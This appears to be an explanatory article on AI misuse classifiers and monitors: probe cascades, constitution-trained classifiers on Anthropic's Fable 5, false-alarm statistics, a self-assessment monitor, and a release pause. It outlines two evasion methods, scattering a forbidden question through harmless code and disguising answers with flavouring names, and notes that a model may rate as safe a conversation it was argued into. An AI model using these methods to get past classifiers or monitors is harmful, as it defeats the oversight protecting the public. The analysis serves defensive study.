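As in Axelsson's network logs, attacks are rare, so most alarms are false. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms would be correct, given its error rates on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses when they set thresholds and compared detectors.

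They also combined the probe with a larger model in a cascade, which uses two thresholds:

1. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the prompt.
3. If the score is in between, a larger language model reads the prompt and decides.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the best cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. It sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. A cascade could match or exceed Flash's accuracy at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. Sending Flash more prompts than the best cascade did made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was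 more accurate than Flash on the prompts the probe scored as clear cases.

A cascade can correct the probe only where the probe is uncertain. In the invented example, the averaging probe scores the long malicious prompt at −0.9975 and a harmless one at −1. Lowering the threshold enough to send the malicious prompt to the larger model would also send a great many harmless prompts, and the cascade would lose most of its compute savings.

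## Claude Fable 5's misuse classifiers in public use

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which it kept from general release. Classifiers screen prompts to Fable 5 and send any on restricted subjects to an older, weaker model. Like malware detectors, these classifiers look for bad inputs, but they also flagged ordinary questions, and independent testers counted some of these false alarms.

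*Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the restricted subjects as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. At launch, Anthropic's own apps switched flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 in what Anthropic calls a fallback, and users saw a message about the switch. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they turned the fallback on, according to The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

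### Training from a written constitution

Anthropic's researchers published the method behind such classifiers in January 2025. It starts from a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For example, a constitution can forbid instructions for making mustard gas and permit recipes for mustard. Training then takes three steps:

1. A language model writes many example prompts and answers for each category on the list, forbidden and allowed.
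2. The designers vary the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques.
3. They train one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge answers. The second reads an answer while the model is still writing it and can stop it partway.

If the designers learn of a new danger, they can write a rule for it and generate new training data without waiting for real attacks.

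Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions, and found none. But the early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, though it increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

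By January 2026 the researchers had identified two kinds of attack that the classifiers handled badly. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as a computer program, and has the model put them back together. In the other, the model disguises its answer, for example by using the names of food flavourings for chemicals. A classifier that sees only the prompt or only the answer can easily miss these attacks. The new version judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It is also a cascade, in which a probe screens everything and a larger classifier examines what the probe flags. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

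A constitution gives much broader coverage than a few dozen labelled attacks, because the language model generates variations in each category that nobody had to collect. Still, all the examples come from a list that somebody wrote and disguises that somebody already knew. The list already included the forbidden chemistry in the two attacks, but no training example presented it in the form they used.

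The Batch describes a similar cascade on Claude Opus 5, a later model, in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The cascade checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools, and any of these can trigger a fallback to the weaker model, even if the user's question is harmless.

### False alarms at launch

The classifiers on Fable 5 flagged even the question "What is protein?" Anthropic said fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers found higher rates, especially on scientific questions. The table gives figures collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

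| Test | Content | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult questions from many disciplines | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions on two restricted subjects | Nearly 100% |

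The prompts came from people measuring the model's abilities, so almost none of these flags could have stopped an attack. Some were still correct under Anthropic's rules, which restrict certain subjects no matter who asks.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference of 37.6 percentage points is the share of questions that were flagged and that Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the test. Only about a tenth of GPQA Diamond is biology, so many of the flagged questions must have been on chemistry or physics.

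The choice of scoring hardly affected the company's overall index, which covers a wide range of work. Fable 5 scored 75.14% with fallbacks and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures.

An average over sessions hides concentrated false alarms in the same way. If $w_k$ is the share of sessions on subject k, and $F_k$ is the share of those sessions with a fallback, the overall rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k F_k$$

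Suppose 3% of sessions concern biology, chemistry or computer security, and every one of them has a fallback. If 1% of all other sessions also have one, the overall rate is about 4%. That is under 5%, but nobody can discuss those three subjects with the model without interruption. If the same 4% were spread evenly over all subjects, it would be a minor nuisance for everyone.

The overall fallback rate can fall without any change to the classifiers if biologists give up on the model after a few fallbacks, because biology then makes up a smaller share of sessions.

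The harm from a false alarm depends on the task. Opus 4.8 answered most of the flagged GPQA questions correctly, so a false alarm on a similar question would often do little harm. The harm may be greater on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it carried out alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that involved a switch to Opus 4.8. These were different tasks, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

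Testers could also overlook the switch, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

### Why Anthropic accepted the trade

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected many false alarms and knew they would frustrate legitimate users. Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it considered the possible harm catastrophic.

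Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic expects capable attackers to exploit this by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research.

The company therefore set the classifier to block a "safety margin" of content that, according to its post, is very likely benign. Waiting for more precise classifiers instead would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

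This reasoning fits signal detection theory's rule for setting a threshold, with attackers in place of the rare bombs in the airport example. The fallback is another reason for a low threshold, because a user loses less by getting a weaker model's answer than by getting none. If the fallback makes a false alarm one-tenth as harmful, the likelihood ratio required for an alarm also falls to one-tenth of its previous value. Anthropic gives no figures for the harm from errors or the share of attackers, so readers cannot use the rule to determine whether its threshold was right.

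The false alarms also occurred where they may have done the most harm, since Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. The difference between the two models could matter a great deal to a researcher working on a treatment, but that loss counts for very little in a rate averaged over everyone's sessions.

### The biology update

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. Anthropic's staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier.

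| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Biology fallbacks, as an index | 100 | About 15 |
| Everyday health and educational questions | Often blocked | Far fewer fallbacks |
| Virology, toxicology and molecular design | Blocked | Still blocked |
| Model that answers flagged prompts | Opus 4.8 at launch | Opus 5 |

The index reflects Anthropic's figure of an 85% reduction, measured across its products. Anthropic published no absolute rates. Almost all biology queries were blocked at launch, so the reduction suggests that roughly 15% still are, provided that people ask the same mix of questions and that the reduction is measured from the launch rate.

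Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for either version. It reports that the new classifier still "generally" fires on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. The missing rates matter because raising the threshold alone can reduce false alarms by 85%. In the Gaussian example from the first section, harmless inputs follow N(0,1) and harmful ones follow N(3,1). A threshold of −1 flags 84% of harmless inputs and misses 0.003% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold to 1.14 reduces false alarms by 85%, to just under 13%, but increases misses roughly a thousandfold, to about 3%.

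Retraining can avoid some of this loss by separating the two groups' scores further. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at recognising subtle differences between benign and dual-use questions, so the improvement probably comes from more than a change of threshold. Without miss rates, though, nobody outside the company can tell how much protection it gave up.

Anthropic did not intend the update to make Fable 5 suitable for professional biology research or drug development. It plans to serve those users through trusted access programs, such as its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to other Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. A classifier that reads only the text cannot tell whether a question comes from a verified researcher. The same question is less likely to be malicious when it does, so the cost rule allows a higher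 threshold for that person.

### A monitor that asks the model itself

Anthropic also runs a detector that depends less on a list of forbidden subjects. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes this monitor, which had been in use since June when Anthropic announced it in October. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

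The method needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports that an assessment takes about ten extra tokens and adds less than 2% to the computing required, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards.

Business Today reports that the monitor's assessments go to further safety monitoring and offline review, that users never see them, and that the existing classifiers still stop harmful requests in real time. The monitor itself does not block anything. It runs on a large part of Claude's traffic and is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5.

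On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

The 78% is the share of the stronger classifier's detections that self-assessment also flags, not the share of all misuse that self-assessment catches. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier finds 800, of which self-assessment flags 624. Self-assessment catches 62% of the misuse if it flags none of the other 200 and 82% if it flags all of them, but the published figure would be 78% either way. It would also stay at 78% if there were another 10,000 harmful conversations that neither detector flagged.

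If the two detectors missed conversations independently, self-assessment would also catch about 78% of the remaining 200. They probably don't, because a harmful request that one language model misses will often get past another. Claude is also judging a conversation it took part in, so an argument that gets it to help with something harmful may also lead it to rate the conversation as safe. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the monitor can miss harmful activity, especially when people try to evade it.

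If Anthropic measured the false-positive rate against the same classifier, real misuse that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false alarm, and the true rate would be lower than 1%. Such cases probably exist, since Zhang and colleagues report that the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

Prothom Alo reports that researchers tested the monitor on harms it had not learned from examples by removing certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks from its training data, and Claude still identified 90% of such threats. The probes for malicious prompts did far worse on most unseen datasets, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

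This is probably because Claude had learned about fraud and hacking from its general training, regardless of what the researchers left out of the monitor's examples. Image models similarly benefited when their earlier training had included the supposed outliers. The result is therefore good evidence that a monitor can recognise known kinds of misuse without its designer listing every one, but weaker evidence that it can recognise attack methods nobody has yet written about.

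### How many alarms would be true

Anthropic does not say what share of conversations are high priority. If it were 1 in 10,000, a million conversations would include 100 of them, and the monitor would flag 94. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 9,999 of the other 999,900 conversations. By the base-rate formula, the share of alarms that are true would be

$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.0001}{0.94 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0093$$

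or about 1 in 107. The result depends heavily on the assumed share, as the table shows for the same detection and false-positive rates.

| Share of conversations that are high priority | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.93% |

For half the alarms to be true in the last case, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,600.

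These figures understate the monitor's usefulness. Some of the other alarms will be for real misuse of lower priority, and reviewers can use the priority scores to decide what to read first. A false alarm also does less harm here than on the launch classifiers, because it takes up a reviewer's time but does not interrupt the user. Reviewers can work with a 1% rate, but it would be hard to accept in a classifier that blocks answers, which is one reason to keep monitoring and blocking separate.

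Reviewers can learn more by adding up the alarms for each customer. A customer with 1,000 harmless conversations should set off about 10 alarms, so several hundred would stand out. Prothom Alo reports that in August the monitor found more than 100,000 incidents related to child sexual abuse, all connected to one customer, and that Anthropic reported them to the authorities.

Adding up alarms works less well if false alarms cluster. A toxicology lecturer might set off hundreds for the same innocent reason, much as 3% of sessions had about three-quarters of the fallbacks in the example of session averages. Adding up alarms also doesn't help with someone who needs only one conversation to get dangerous information, so real-time classifiers have to stop that person.

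### New releases wait for better classifiers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause had already delayed some launches, and Amodei described such delays as costly.

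As a separate measure, the essay announced a six-week delay in training the next model, from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will use the delay to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up computing systems that better protect its models from theft.

The release pause reverses Anthropic's choice in June, when it released Fable 5 behind a deliberately broad classifier and reduced the false alarms afterwards. A broad classifier protects against misuse within the subjects it blocks, if it recognises the subject. It offers little protection against a request in an unfamiliar disguise, and missing one becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more capable. In the statement about the pause, Amodei does not specify whether misses or false alarms kept the classifiers below the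 standard, or what error rates would be low enough to resume releases.
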